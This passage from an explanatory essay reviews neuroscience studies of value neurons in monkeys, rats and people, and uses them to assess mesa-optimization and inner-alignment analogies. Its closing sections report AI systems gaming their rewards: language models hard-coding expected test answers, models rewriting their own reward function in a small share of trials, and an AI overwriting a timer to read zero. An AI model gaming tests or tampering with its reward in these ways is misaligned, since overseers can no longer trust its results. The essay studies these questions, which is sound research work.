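Of the studies of these neurons, this one comes closest to meeting the demand that a measurement can show that a choice went against the agent's own reward. The researchers identified and checked the cells using choices, then used them to judge other choices. The study meets neither of the other two demands, because the monkeys were choosing during the recordings and the calibration used choice data.

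There are also reasons to doubt that the monkeys were making mistakes. The evidence that the neural exchange rate differed from the one implied by the sequential choices is modest (p = 0.02). The neural rate was also about the same on average whichever juice came first, even though the choices differed, and Shi and colleagues say they can't clearly explain this. The monkeys may also have disliked the effort of remembering amounts. If so, taking the favourite juice would have spared them effort that chosen value cells don't register, and the choice would have been reasonable.

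### Changing choices with an electric current

A neuron's activity can track value without affecting what the monkey does. To test whether value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex affect choice, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) electrically stimulated the region while monkeys chose between juices (*Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*). The neurons for different juices are mixed together, so an electrode can't excite only the ones for grape juice. The researchers found two ways to work around this limitation.

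In the first experiment, the offers appeared one at a time, and the researchers applied a current of at least 100 microamperes during one of them. Stimulation during the first offer made the monkeys favour the second (29 sessions), and stimulation during the second made them favour the first (25 sessions), as if the current had disrupted the valuation of the offer on the screen. Stimulation during the second offer, when the monkeys could compare the two, also made their choices less consistent. These effects faded as the researchers reduced the current to 50 and then 25 microamperes.

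The second experiment used offers that appeared together and a current of 50 microamperes. It relied on range adaptation, in which offer value cells spread their firing over whatever range of values is available. Suppose that in one session the grape offers range in value from 0 to 10 and the apple offers from 0 to 5, and both groups of cells fire between 0 and 20 extra impulses per second. Each unit of value then corresponds to two impulses per second in the grape cells and four in the apple cells. If the current adds two impulses per second to every cell, it adds one unit of value to the grape offer but only half a unit to the apple offer, so the monkey should choose grape more often.

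Across 97 sessions with two monkeys, stimulation shifted choices towards the juice with the larger range. The correlation between the shift and the difference in ranges was about 0.34. In 33 cases, the researchers ran two sessions in a row with the same juices and the electrode in the same place, changing only the ranges. The shift again followed the ranges. The monkeys also responded faster during stimulation, as they normally do when the juice they choose is more valuable. Response time is a separate measure from choice, but a current that just made the monkeys more alert might also shorten it.

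The *Peer Review File* published with the study contains several objections, including one reviewer's worry that the monkeys hadn't processed the offers properly during stimulation and had defaulted to the juice they chose most often. Ballesta and colleagues then analyzed only 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often, and the bias was still there.

Another reviewer thought that the strong current might have excited nerve fibres passing through the region, in which case the disruption could have happened elsewhere in the brain. Ballesta and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but they pointed to an experiment in mice in which silencing the region's own cells with light also made choices less consistent.

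A third reviewer asked how a current that makes neurons fire more could make an offer less attractive. One proposed answer is that the current overrides some of the cells, so their output no longer depends on the offer. Suppose both juices are worth 4 and, while grape is on the screen, the current makes a quarter of the cells in each group signal a value of 2. The grape offer then counts as ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 2 = 3.5. The apple offer appears later, without stimulation, and counts as 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, because the current has already added 0.5 in the apple cells, so the monkey favours apple. This explanation is reasonable, but nobody tested it in these monkeys.

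The experiments provide good evidence that activity in the region can influence choices. *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex* makes a slightly stronger claim, that the weaker current increased the subjective value of the offers. The main evidence for this increase is that the monkeys chose differently, but a signal for preference or attention with the same range adaptation might have produced the same change in choices.

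Range adaptation also makes the neurons' firing rates harder to interpret. In the example, four extra impulses represent two units of value in a grape cell and one in an apple cell. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of offers doesn't change monkeys' preferences, so something in the brain must correct for the adaptation. A researcher would have to make the same correction before comparing firing rates from different sessions.

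### Switching the region off

Bhandari takes the effect of the stronger current as evidence that monkeys need the value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex to choose. Stimulation can't establish this, because a region that can influence a decision may not be necessary for it. Silencing the region would test the claim directly.

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, used light to silence the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex in six rats. The rats touched symbols on a screen to choose between flavoured food pellets, such as two banana pellets or three bacon ones. On half the trials, the researchers silenced the region from the start of the trial until the rat chose. If the region supplied the value of each flavour, silencing it should have pushed the exchange rate between flavours towards one to one.

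Across 50 sessions, the exchange rate averaged 1.65 pellets whether the light was on or off, and the test could have detected a change of about a tenth. The rats' choices were equally consistent in both conditions. Gardner's group had already found that silencing the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex made no difference in the same task.

This negative result is informative only if the silencing worked. As evidence that it did, the same rats gave up sooner on a task that previous research had linked to this region, in which each reward required more effort than the last. A reviewer suggested that the rats had practised the pellet choices so often that they no longer needed to evaluate the pellets. Other studies had found the region necessary mainly for unfamiliar comparisons. In response, Gardner and colleagues checked roughly the first 30% of each session, when the rats might not have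 seen a particular pair for weeks. They again found no effect, but agreed that this wasn't a fair test of the reviewer's idea.

By contrast, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) report in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* that silencing the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex while mice chose between juices made their exchange rates change erratically and their choices less consistent. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* describes the results of damaging or silencing the region as conflicting, and lists other areas that represent subjective value, including parts of the frontal cortex and striatum. Gardner and colleagues think several overlapping circuits can support economic choice. If so, the orbitofrontal neurons might carry a value signal that a well-trained rat can choose without, and a researcher who recorded only there might miss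 the signal that determined the choice.

Researchers also disagree about what the orbitofrontal cortex contributes when an animal does use it. The reviewer who raised the problem of passing fibres doubted that monkeys compare offers there. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, a later paper, reports that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison without changing the value of the offers.

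### Value, preference or identity

Hayden and Niv accept that the firing of many orbitofrontal neurons correlates with value, but doubt that the neurons represent it. One reason is that the neurons' responses depend on which other rewards are available. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to reward B when the monkey could also get a better reward, A, and strongly to B when the alternative was a worse one, C. Such a signal shows only that B is better than C and worse than A, which the monkey's choices already show.

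Not every study found such dependence. In the experiment that Harvard University describes, neurons responded to a juice in the same way whichever other juice accompanied it. Range adaptation might explain the discrepancy if the neurons adjust slowly to the rewards available in a session and do not adjust to changes from one trial to the next. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this possibility but think a simpler explanation is that the neurons represent relative preference. The neurons would then reflect the result of comparing the options instead of supplying the values to be compared.

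Researchers can try to separate valuation from comparison by presenting the options one at a time. Hayden and Niv cite studies in which activity followed the value of the first option, then the difference in value between the two once the second appeared. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues also found many neurons that encode this difference when the second option appears (*Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, 2019). Even the response to the first option partly reflected how likely the animal was to choose it.

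Another objection is that the neurons may identify the option without encoding its value. Most neurons in the region show no relation to value, and among the rest, some fire more for better options and some fire less. Suppose each neuron responds to three options with three different strengths, in an order unrelated to value. Of the six possible orders, one rises with value and one falls, so a third of the neurons would look like value neurons by chance. With four options, the share drops to one in twelve.

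This objection is strongest for experiments with only a few options. Hayden and Niv apply it to a study by Erin Rich and Joni Wallis, who could tell from neural activity which of four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 millilitres, a monkey was considering. The activity might instead have identified the familiar pictures that stood for these amounts. The objection is less convincing for experiments that offered two juices in many amounts, because a cell's responses would have to follow the order of value across many offers.

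Hayden and Niv's own explanation is that animals often learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. They cite a 2011 study by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw in which people saw both what they had won and what the other option would have paid. After each result, people became more inclined towards one option and correspondingly less inclined towards the other, and signals in the striatum changed in the same way. Someone estimating each option's worth separately would have no reason to link the two. A tendency to choose one option is always relative to the others, which would explain why neural responses depend on the alternatives.

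In the juice experiments, such tendencies would have to concern the juices themselves, since the side on which each juice appeared varied at random, and they would have to cover many combinations of amounts. A monkey that had learned them would have something quite close to an exchange rate between the juices, even if no neuron represented the worth of a juice by itself.

Hayden and Niv propose a test meant to rule out the identity explanation. It compares a pair of stimuli that each signal 0.1 millilitres of juice with a single stimulus that signals 0.2. The monkey has never seen the pair together, so it can't have learned a separate response to it. The total amount of juice is the same, so the test works even if the second 0.1 millilitres is worth less than the first, or if firing doesn't rise in proportion to value. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the monkey might not realise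 that it will get both amounts.

In 2021 Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run this test. The nearest experiments offered monkeys bundles of two rewards. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) let monkeys drink until one reward in a bundle had lost more appeal than the other. The monkeys' choices and the neurons' responses both changed to match. This counts against the idea that the neurons only signal which reward it is, because the reward was the same before and after. The experiment doesn't show that the response to a new pair equals the response to a single reward of the same total value. The researchers also measured the loss of appeal by the monkeys' choices.

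### False value neurons

In *Striatal Action-Value Neurons Reconsidered* (2018), Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein also give a statistical reason to doubt some reports of value neurons. In many experiments on the striatum, animals learn by trial and error how often each action is rewarded, so the value of an action changes gradually. A neuron's firing also drifts, for instance because the electrode shifts. Suppose a neuron's firing rises from five to eight impulses per second over 200 trials, while the value of pressing the left lever rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The two will correlate strongly even if the neuron's firing is unrelated to the lever. The usual statistical tests treat the 200 trials as independent evidence, but the data show only two slow rises that happened at the same time.

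Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the standard analysis to neurons that couldn't have represented the values in question, including some from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats. The analysis still identified many of them as value neurons. They also argue that a neuron representing the animal's tendency to choose an action can be mistaken for one representing the action's value, a possibility Hayden and Niv also raise.

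Shin, Jang and colleagues replied in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021). They reanalysed earlier recordings from rats and monkeys with tests designed to allow for drift. In the striatum and several areas of the cortex, they still found more neurons related to the value of actions than chance would produce. This is good evidence that drift didn't create the whole effect, but it is less reassuring about any single neuron or about studies that nobody has reanalysed.

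The warning applies much less to the juice experiments. Their offers change at random from one trial to the next, so a slow drift in firing can't track them. The problem could return if researchers compared values that change over a whole session, such as the value of juice, which falls as a monkey drinks its fill.

### Scanning people who aren't choosing

Monkeys in the juice experiments choose on nearly every trial, but researchers can scan people while they only look at things and ask for choices later. In *An Automatic Valuation System in the Human Brain* (2009), Lebreton, Jorge and colleagues showed people pictures of faces, houses and paintings. In some trials people rated how pleasant the picture was, and in others they judged how old the person or object was. Activity in several regions, including the lower middle part of the frontal cortex and the ventral striatum, rose with pleasantness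 even when people were judging age. After the scan, people chose between pairs of pictures, and the earlier activity helped predict which they preferred.

Pleasantness ratings give this study a standard besides choice. A rating is behaviour, but the person doesn't give up one thing to get another. If a picture produced strong activity and a high rating and the person then picked a different one, the activity and the rating would both be evidence against the choice. They might not be independent, since a familiar or striking picture could raise both.

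Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues (2011), in *Choice from Non-Choice*, removed the ratings too. People in the scanner looked at consumer goods one at a time. The researchers used activity in preselected parts of the striatum and middle frontal cortex to predict which goods people would choose outside the scanner. The predictions were better than chance but far from perfect.

In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (2014), Smith, Bernheim and colleagues tested whether brain data could predict choices that people haven't yet been offered, a use Bernheim had discussed. The researchers recorded participants' brain responses to foods while the participants weren't making decisions, then built a statistical model linking those responses to later choices. They tested the model on foods and people they hadn't used to build it, and it did well enough for them to call the approach feasible.

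All three studies meet the requirement that the agent make no choice during the measurement, but they differ on whether calibration uses choices. Smith and colleagues needed choices to train their model to interpret each pattern of activity. A simpler rule is that people prefer whichever item produces more activity in a particular brain region. This rule requires no choices from the person in the scanner, but researchers know which region to use largely because earlier studies matched its activity to choices.

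None of the three studies was designed to show that a choice was a mistake, because each treated later choices as the right answers. Researchers could look for mistakes by checking whether people were more likely to regret or exchange an item they chose when the scan had predicted a different choice. That evidence would come from later behaviour, and some of it, such as exchanging an item, would itself be a choice.

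### Forecasts that beat the subjects' own choices

Brain activity can sometimes predict what a market will do better than the choices of the people scanned. In *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson scanned 30 people while they decided whether to help fund projects from a crowdfunding website. Activity in both the nucleus accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex predicted each person's choices. Only nucleus accumbens activity also forecast which projects would reach their funding goals online weeks later, which the group's own decisions failed to do. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study.

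Knutson and his colleagues explain this by dividing a choice into parts. People's early emotional responses to a project may be much the same, while later considerations, such as whether it suits their budget or tastes, vary more. The choice combines both, so the shared part is easier to see in activity in the nucleus accumbens than in the choice itself. In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (2025), Genevsky, Tong and Knutson found that forecasts based on people's choices depended on how well the group represented the market. Forecasts based on brain activity held up better when the group was unrepresentative.

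These results show that a brain signal can contain useful information that the person's choice leaves out, but not that the choice was wrong. Someone who is excited by a documentary but declines to fund it because the rent is due has not made a mistake, even if thousands of strangers fund it. The studies also use other people's choices as the standard, so they still depend on choice. And because the people in the scanner were deciding what to fund, this evidence doesn't even meet the requirement that the agent make no choice during the measurement.

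### Training a preference

If training changes what people choose but not the goods themselves, a measure of value independent of choice should stay the same. Rotem Botvinik-Nezer, Tom Salomon and Tom Schonberg came close to testing this in *Enhanced bottom-up and reduced top-down fMRI activity* (2020). They showed 36 people pictures of snacks and, for some snacks, cued them to press a button as fast as they could, with no reward for pressing it. Such training makes people more likely to choose the cued snacks over others they had liked equally, and the effect can last for months.

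The researchers scanned people as they passively viewed the snacks before the training, just after it and a month later. Just after the training, the cued snacks produced more activity in visual areas and in frontal regions associated with value. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign that activity in such regions follows preference. The result is also consistent with the view that the training made the cued snacks more valuable, which is the relativity problem again. On either view, a scan taken that day would have tended to match the altered choices, so it could not have shown that the training had misled people.

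In scans a month later, activity in the frontal value regions had risen for all the snacks, cued or not, but people still preferred the cued ones. The snacks may have become equally valuable again, and people may have kept choosing the cued ones for some other reason, such as noticing them first. In that case, the scans would have picked up a difference between value and choice. Alternatively, the cued snacks may still have been more valuable, but by too little for a scanner to detect. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need another measure of how much people valued the snacks, such as how much they enjoyed eating them.

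## What the evidence means for mesa-optimization analogies

AI safety researchers often describe people as agents whose goals have diverged from the process that shaped them. One common example is a couple who use contraception even though evolution favoured people who left descendants. Another is someone who refuses a drug even though it would strongly activate the brain's reward system. The vocabulary for these comparisons comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

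Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Training a neural network is also a search, for connection strengths that score well on what they call the base objective. This search may produce a network that itself searches for plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and that internal objective is its mesa-objective.

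The two objectives can differ without anyone noticing during training. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and every door it meets in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things will score equally well. To tell them apart, researchers could build a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioral objective, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour and is close to revealed preference. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, namely to behave like a bottle cap, so having one doesn't show that a system pursues a goal. A mesa-objective depends on how the system works inside. To find one in a brain, researchers would need to identify a neural signal that represents the goal, and to do so without relying on how well the signal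 matches choices.

It isn't clear that people meet the strict definition of an optimizer, because nobody has found a single objective stored in the brain. *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* (Byrnes, 2020) uses a looser definition that counts people as optimizers if they at least sometimes plan ahead to reach goals, even if those goals are inconsistent and change with context. This definition is reasonable, but under it a person may have no single mesa-objective to measure.

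Comparisons between brains and mesa-optimizers can involve any of three trainers.

| Trainer | What it trains | Base objective | Mesa-objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The whole brain, over many generations | Inclusive genetic fitness | The person's goals |
| The brain's reward system | The cortex, over one lifetime | The innate reward function, which determines r | The goals the cortex learns |
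| Dopamine prediction errors | A network centred on the prefrontal cortex, over many tasks | Expected total r across those tasks | Whatever the network's own faster learning pursues |

### Evolution as the trainer

Inclusive genetic fitness is, roughly, an organism's success in passing on its genes, through its own offspring and by helping relatives reproduce. Biologists can estimate it by counting descendants and relatives, without recording neural signals or knowing what anyone wanted. A couple who have no children and don't help relatives raise theirs have low fitness, whatever their reasons.

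In this case, choices are good evidence of divergence. If the couple understand how reproduction works and deliberately avoid it, they aren't trying to maximise their fitness. This reasoning isn't circular, because fitness isn't defined by what people choose. Contraceptive use alone is weaker evidence, since parents who space out their births may end up with more surviving grandchildren. The couple's choice also doesn't show which goals they have instead.

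Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison with evolution only as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, as proof that such divergence can occur. They don't expect it to withstand close scrutiny. One weakness is that evolution doesn't adjust a person's goals during their life. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes attributes the brain's learning algorithms and reward functions to evolution, but thinks each person builds their intelligence from scratch by learning. The couple's goals could therefore have diverged from fitness because evolution produced a reward function that doesn't match fitness, or because the couple learned goals that don't match their reward function.

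### The reward system as the trainer

Byrnes thinks that the neocortex learns, plans and acts, while regions beneath it "steer" it by sending rewards and other signals. He calls such a learner a steered optimizer. In the scenario Hubinger and colleagues describe, training may take millions of runs and can produce an algorithm that nobody understands. A steered optimizer starts with a known learning algorithm and may need only one long run, during which it acquires goals from the signals it receives. For example, someone who finds a new food delicious acquires the goal of eating it again, and may plan a trip to a different shop to buy more.

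A couple using contraception may be getting exactly what their reward system rewards, since sex is probably rewarding whether or not it leads to a child. If so, their behaviour diverges from fitness but not from reward. The mice that learned to prefer a glucose-like molecule with no usable energy are a similar but better-tested case. They learned from a signal that normally accompanies energy, much as the agent in the maze might learn to seek red.

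Byrnes has also applied this analogy to the salt-starved rats that approached a lever they had previously avoided. He sees the rats as a success because the genome "tried" to give them the goal of eating salt when they need it, and they acquired that goal. A reader objected that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, but the rats ended up with complicated machinery that doesn't represent fitness at all. Byrnes and the reader are using different base objectives. The rats' behaviour is consistent with their bodily needs even though they have no concept of fitness.

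Byrnes suggested that the lower brain regions might reward the cortex for beginning to expect salt and penalise it for ceasing to. He noted that this resembles potential-based shaping, with the strength of the expectation as the potential. If the resemblance is exact, the rats' choices and even a perfect recording of their prediction errors could not distinguish his proposal from a simpler reward for tasting salt. Researchers would instead have to find the circuit that delivers the extra reward.

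In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes locates the brain's reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem and complains that almost nobody who works on both neuroscience and AI studies it. This may be a fair criticism of theorists, but physiologists have traced signals about sugar and water through these regions to dopamine neurons. Their work is the best evidence about the base objective in this analogy, though it doesn't put different rewards on a common scale.

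A reader of the post asked why anyone should believe that the brain uses reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that this is controversial and depends largely on the definition. The brain doesn't run the algorithms that computer scientists currently publish under that name, but it does tend to repeat what has worked before. This broader definition is easier to defend, but it doesn't imply that the brain contains a single number r.

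Butlin (2021) raises the same doubt in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*. Butlin considers whether AI systems should serve people by learning their reward functions, and defines a person's reward function as their innate disposition to treat stimuli as having value for the purpose of learning. Under this definition, food, sex and some social interactions are rewards, but ice cream, books and particular friendships aren't, because people have to learn to value them.

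This definition doesn't depend on what a person chooses today, as a test of divergence requires. But researchers would have to separate innate rewards from learned ones, which is difficult even for a drink of water, because its taste may already predict its effect on the body. Butlin also points out that people seem to have several systems for learning values. If these use different reward functions, a person has no single reward function to diverge from. And if reinforcement learning is a poor model of people, a person may have no reward function at all.

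### Dopamine as the trainer of a second learner

Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018), researchers at DeepMind, offer another version of the analogy. They propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, together with connected regions, to become a learning system in its own right. Dopamine slowly changes the strength of the network's connections until the network can learn a new task through changes in its activity alone.

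They demonstrated this with an artificial network that repeatedly chose between left and right. Each side had some probability of giving a reward, and the probabilities changed from one problem to the next. After training the network on many such problems, the researchers froze its connections and gave it new problems. It still tried both sides and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for the purpose. When the two probabilities had always added to 1 in training, the network used this to find the better side faster.

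*Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, 2018), an article for general readers, compares this with a 1940s experiment by Harry Harlow. Monkeys chose six times between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food, then moved on to a new pair. After enough pairs, they guessed on the first trial and used the result to choose correctly from then on. They had learned how to learn which object hid the food, and the artificial network did much the same with pictures it had never seen.

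The fast learner can work differently from the process that trained it. In a task where payoffs were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile, the network with frozen connections learned faster in volatile periods, as people do. Its learning rates were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used in training. But this is a difference in how the two systems learn, not in what they pursue. Someone who switches contraceptives after reading about a side effect has learned within minutes, without having to experience the side effect, and may still be pursuing the same ends.

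Wang and Kurth-Nelson did not test whether their network's goal differed from its training reward. The network received each reward as an input, so a researcher could feed it false inputs indicating a reward for choosing left when only choosing right was rewarded. The network would presumably choose left, which would show that it followed the input rather than the actual reward. Even then, it might not be a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, since a network can learn to favour the better side without searching through plans.

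Researchers can't easily run this test on a brain, because they would first have to find the input that carries reward information to the prefrontal cortex. Monkeys' prefrontal neurons encode the last choice, the last reward, the current value of each option and the next choice. But the experimenters calculated the option values from the monkey's recent rewards and choices, so the recordings can't reveal a goal that differs from both the rewards and the choices.

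Dopamine isn't a clean measure of the base objective either. In one experiment that Wang and Kurth-Nelson discuss, one of two targets gave juice, and the targets occasionally swapped roles. Once a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other changed too, before it had any new experience of that other target. The training signal therefore included an inference about the task, which may have come from the network being trained. In machine learning, the programmer's reward comes from outside the network, even if the prediction error partly depends on the network's predictions.

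### When refusing a drug goes against reward

Byrnes describes someone who avoids trying a drug for fear of becoming addicted. He imagines that an alien wanted people to take the drug, so it designed the brain to adopt the drug as a goal after detecting its chemical signature. A person who understands this mechanism can defeat it by never taking the first dose. Byrnes considers this a typical failure of inner alignment, the problem of making a learner's goals match its base objective.

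Whether the person's goals diverge from reward depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose a dose brings a reward of 10 at once and a penalty of 2 on every later day. With a daily discount factor of 0.5, the penalties add up to −2, so the dose is worth 8 and refusing it gives up reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties add up to −18, so the dose is worth −8 and a perfect reward maximiser would refuse it too. Refusing might also bring a reward of its own, such as the approval of friends. If that approval is worth 9, refusing brings more reward than taking the dose with either discount factor.

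A researcher who inferred reward from a person's refusal would choose rewards and a discount factor that made refusing the best option. With that method, the researcher could never find that anyone's goals had diverged from their reward. To test whether a person's goal has diverged, the researcher must determine the rewards and the discount factor without using the refusal.

Calling a drug "known to be rewarding" doesn't settle whether someone who refuses it gives up much reward. Often the evidence is that people and animals keep taking the drug, which is a fact about their choices. If the evidence is that the drug releases dopamine, the stimulation experiments raise the possibility that it produces a false prediction error and little or no reward. Someone who refuses it may then give up very little. The same is true if reward means "liking" and they wouldn't much enjoy the drug.

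Recordings don't settle the discount factor either. At the rate Campbell and colleagues estimated from mouse dopamine circuits, tomorrow's withdrawal symptoms would not count, and almost every prudent refusal would go against reward. More likely, people also use longer-range forecasts that this circuit doesn't reflect.

A fairer test would fix the measures in advance. Researchers could ask patients who had already received an opioid in hospital how pleasant it was, measure how quickly they learned about cues that preceded it, and estimate how bad they expected withdrawal to be. If patients for whom every measure favoured another dose still refused it, this would be some evidence that their goals had diverged from reward, although the measures might miss a reward for refusing.

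### Does reward teach goals or set them?

The argument so far assumes that people would pursue reward unless something went wrong. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) rejects this assumption for many trained agents. Turner argues that reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it. If someone eats pizza and the taste produces reward, that reward may strengthen thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby", but it strengthens the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if they were already thinking it.

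Some algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that such an algorithm would send you across the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. The guarantee relies on conditions that don't hold in real life, where an agent that tried every action would soon die. On this view, a person's refusal of a first dose needs no special explanation, because they have never had drug-seeking thoughts reinforced and can foresee that the drug would change what they care about.

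Turner also responds to the argument that training on reward must select for agents that want reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a red goal, training selects equally for wanting reward, wanting to reach the goal and wanting to reach red things. This is a good reason not to assume either that a trained agent wants reward or that it doesn't.

People don't clearly fit either description. Turner concedes that most people who weren't very hungry would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. *Reward button alignment* argues that a brain-like AI with access to a reward button would come to want people to press it, much as people and animals become addicted to drugs. Rats that press a lever for brain stimulation seem to support this, but they may simply have acquired a strong tendency to press.

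Turner limits the claim to certain model-free methods, which adjust behaviour without a model of the world. This limit may be hard to maintain because model-free training can produce a second learner that works differently, as it did in DeepMind's network. A learner that receives reward as an input could come to pursue reward.

De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, suggests that reward signals are evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", and that the mind pursues this value rather than the signals. He compares this with vision, in which we use signals from the retina to judge distance. A drug that triggers reward signals would then be like an optical illusion, because someone who knows where the signal comes from can disregard it. Refusing the drug would be consistent with their existing pursuit of basic value.

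This fits how some people think about their own rewards. A reader of Byrnes's post wrote that an imagined pleasure, such as endlessly eating a wonderful cake, might turn out to feel empty. The reader thought that feeling would be a better guide to their values than the prediction. Byrnes asked whether they would still eat the cake if it contained a tiny robot that replaced the emptiness with deep fulfilment. The reader said no, so they trusted the signal only as long as nobody had tampered with it.

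De Font-Reaulx's theory depends on basic value, which is even harder to measure than r. He defines it by its role in regulating motivation, and it need not correspond to anything in the outside world. If someone refuses a drug, we can always say that they judged its basic value to be low. To avoid the circularity of revealed preference, researchers would need to detect that judgement independently of the choice, for example by showing that information about a drug's source changes a neural estimate of value before the person chooses.

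### Artificial systems with a known reward

Programmers of artificial agents know the training reward because they wrote it. In his post on reward functions, Byrnes notes that an agent trained with +1 for winning a board game and −1 for losing gets better at winning, while swapping the two numbers makes it better at losing. The programmers don't know what goal the agent has learned. When researchers study people, they have to infer both the reward and the goal, often from the same behaviour.

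A researcher who knows an agent's reward can test directly whether the agent seeks it, by offering a choice between finishing a task without reward and getting the reward without finishing the task. Turner proposes such a test in a later post, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. By then, language models often cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected test answers directly into their code. Turner classes this as finding an unintended way to do the task rather than seeking the reward signal for its own sake.

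In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that could be gamed in increasingly serious ways, then gave them a chance to rewrite their own reward function. The models did so in well under 1% of trials. This is evidence that the training had not given them a general tendency to tamper with their reward, though it doesn't show what goals they had instead. A reader of Turner's later post gave a counterexample in which an AI, told to minimise the time a calculation took, overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. That looks more like an attack on the measurement itself, though the AI may have understood the task as minimising the timer's reading.

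A model's written reasoning doesn't necessarily show whether reward is its final goal. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may have reward as its final goal, be using it to reach some other goal, or be repeating how people write about AI.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a language model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe worked almost as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer as with all of them. The paper calls these "value neurons" because they help predict the chance of success.

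They also looked for "dopamine neurons". They divided the model's answers into paragraphs, had the model complete each partial answer several times and counted how often it succeeded. If the success rate rose from 30% before a paragraph to 80% after it, the prediction error for that paragraph was 0.5, ignoring discounting. A probe could predict these errors from the activity of a small set of neurons. One neuron's activity peaked when the model found a crucial step and dropped when it made a logical mistake. They trained and tested the probe only on paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3, so the result doesn't show that the neurons register small changes.

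Xu and colleagues then switched off the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time. Averaged over four layers, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to 20.3%, while switching off randomly chosen neurons left it at 74.6%. In one layer, switching off the value neurons lowered scores on three reasoning tests by 16 to 40 percentage points but changed scores on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. The researchers call these results preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons.

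Before the model began to answer, the value neurons predicted only moderately well whether it would succeed. Given one question the model would get right and one it would get wrong, they ranked the first higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Question length alone scored 62%, and for one of the four models it predicted success better than the neurons on both tests.

These neurons are better evidence that the model predicts whether its answers will be correct than that it has correctness as a goal. Xu and colleagues defined the reward themselves, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, then searched for activity that predicted it. A model whose goal was to give wrong answers would also benefit from information about which answers were right, so its neurons might look the same. Switching the neurons off shows that the model's reasoning depends on them,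 but it doesn't show what goal that reasoning serves.

The comparison with dopamine is also limited. Phasic dopamine changes what an animal learns, but this study does not show that the language model learns from its "dopamine neurons". The researchers' procedure, rather than the model itself, used a probe of these neurons to choose among four possible next paragraphs. This raised average accuracy across three models to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random.

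Researchers could look for a goal by training a model with an answer key that rewards certain wrong answers. They could then test whether the value neurons respond more to the true answer or the rewarded one, and whether artificially raising the neurons' activity for one answer makes the model choose it. If the neurons responded more to the rewarded answer and controlled the choice, that would be evidence that the model pursued what its training rewarded. If they responded more to the true answer while the model gave the rewarded one, they would be predicting correctness without setting the goal.
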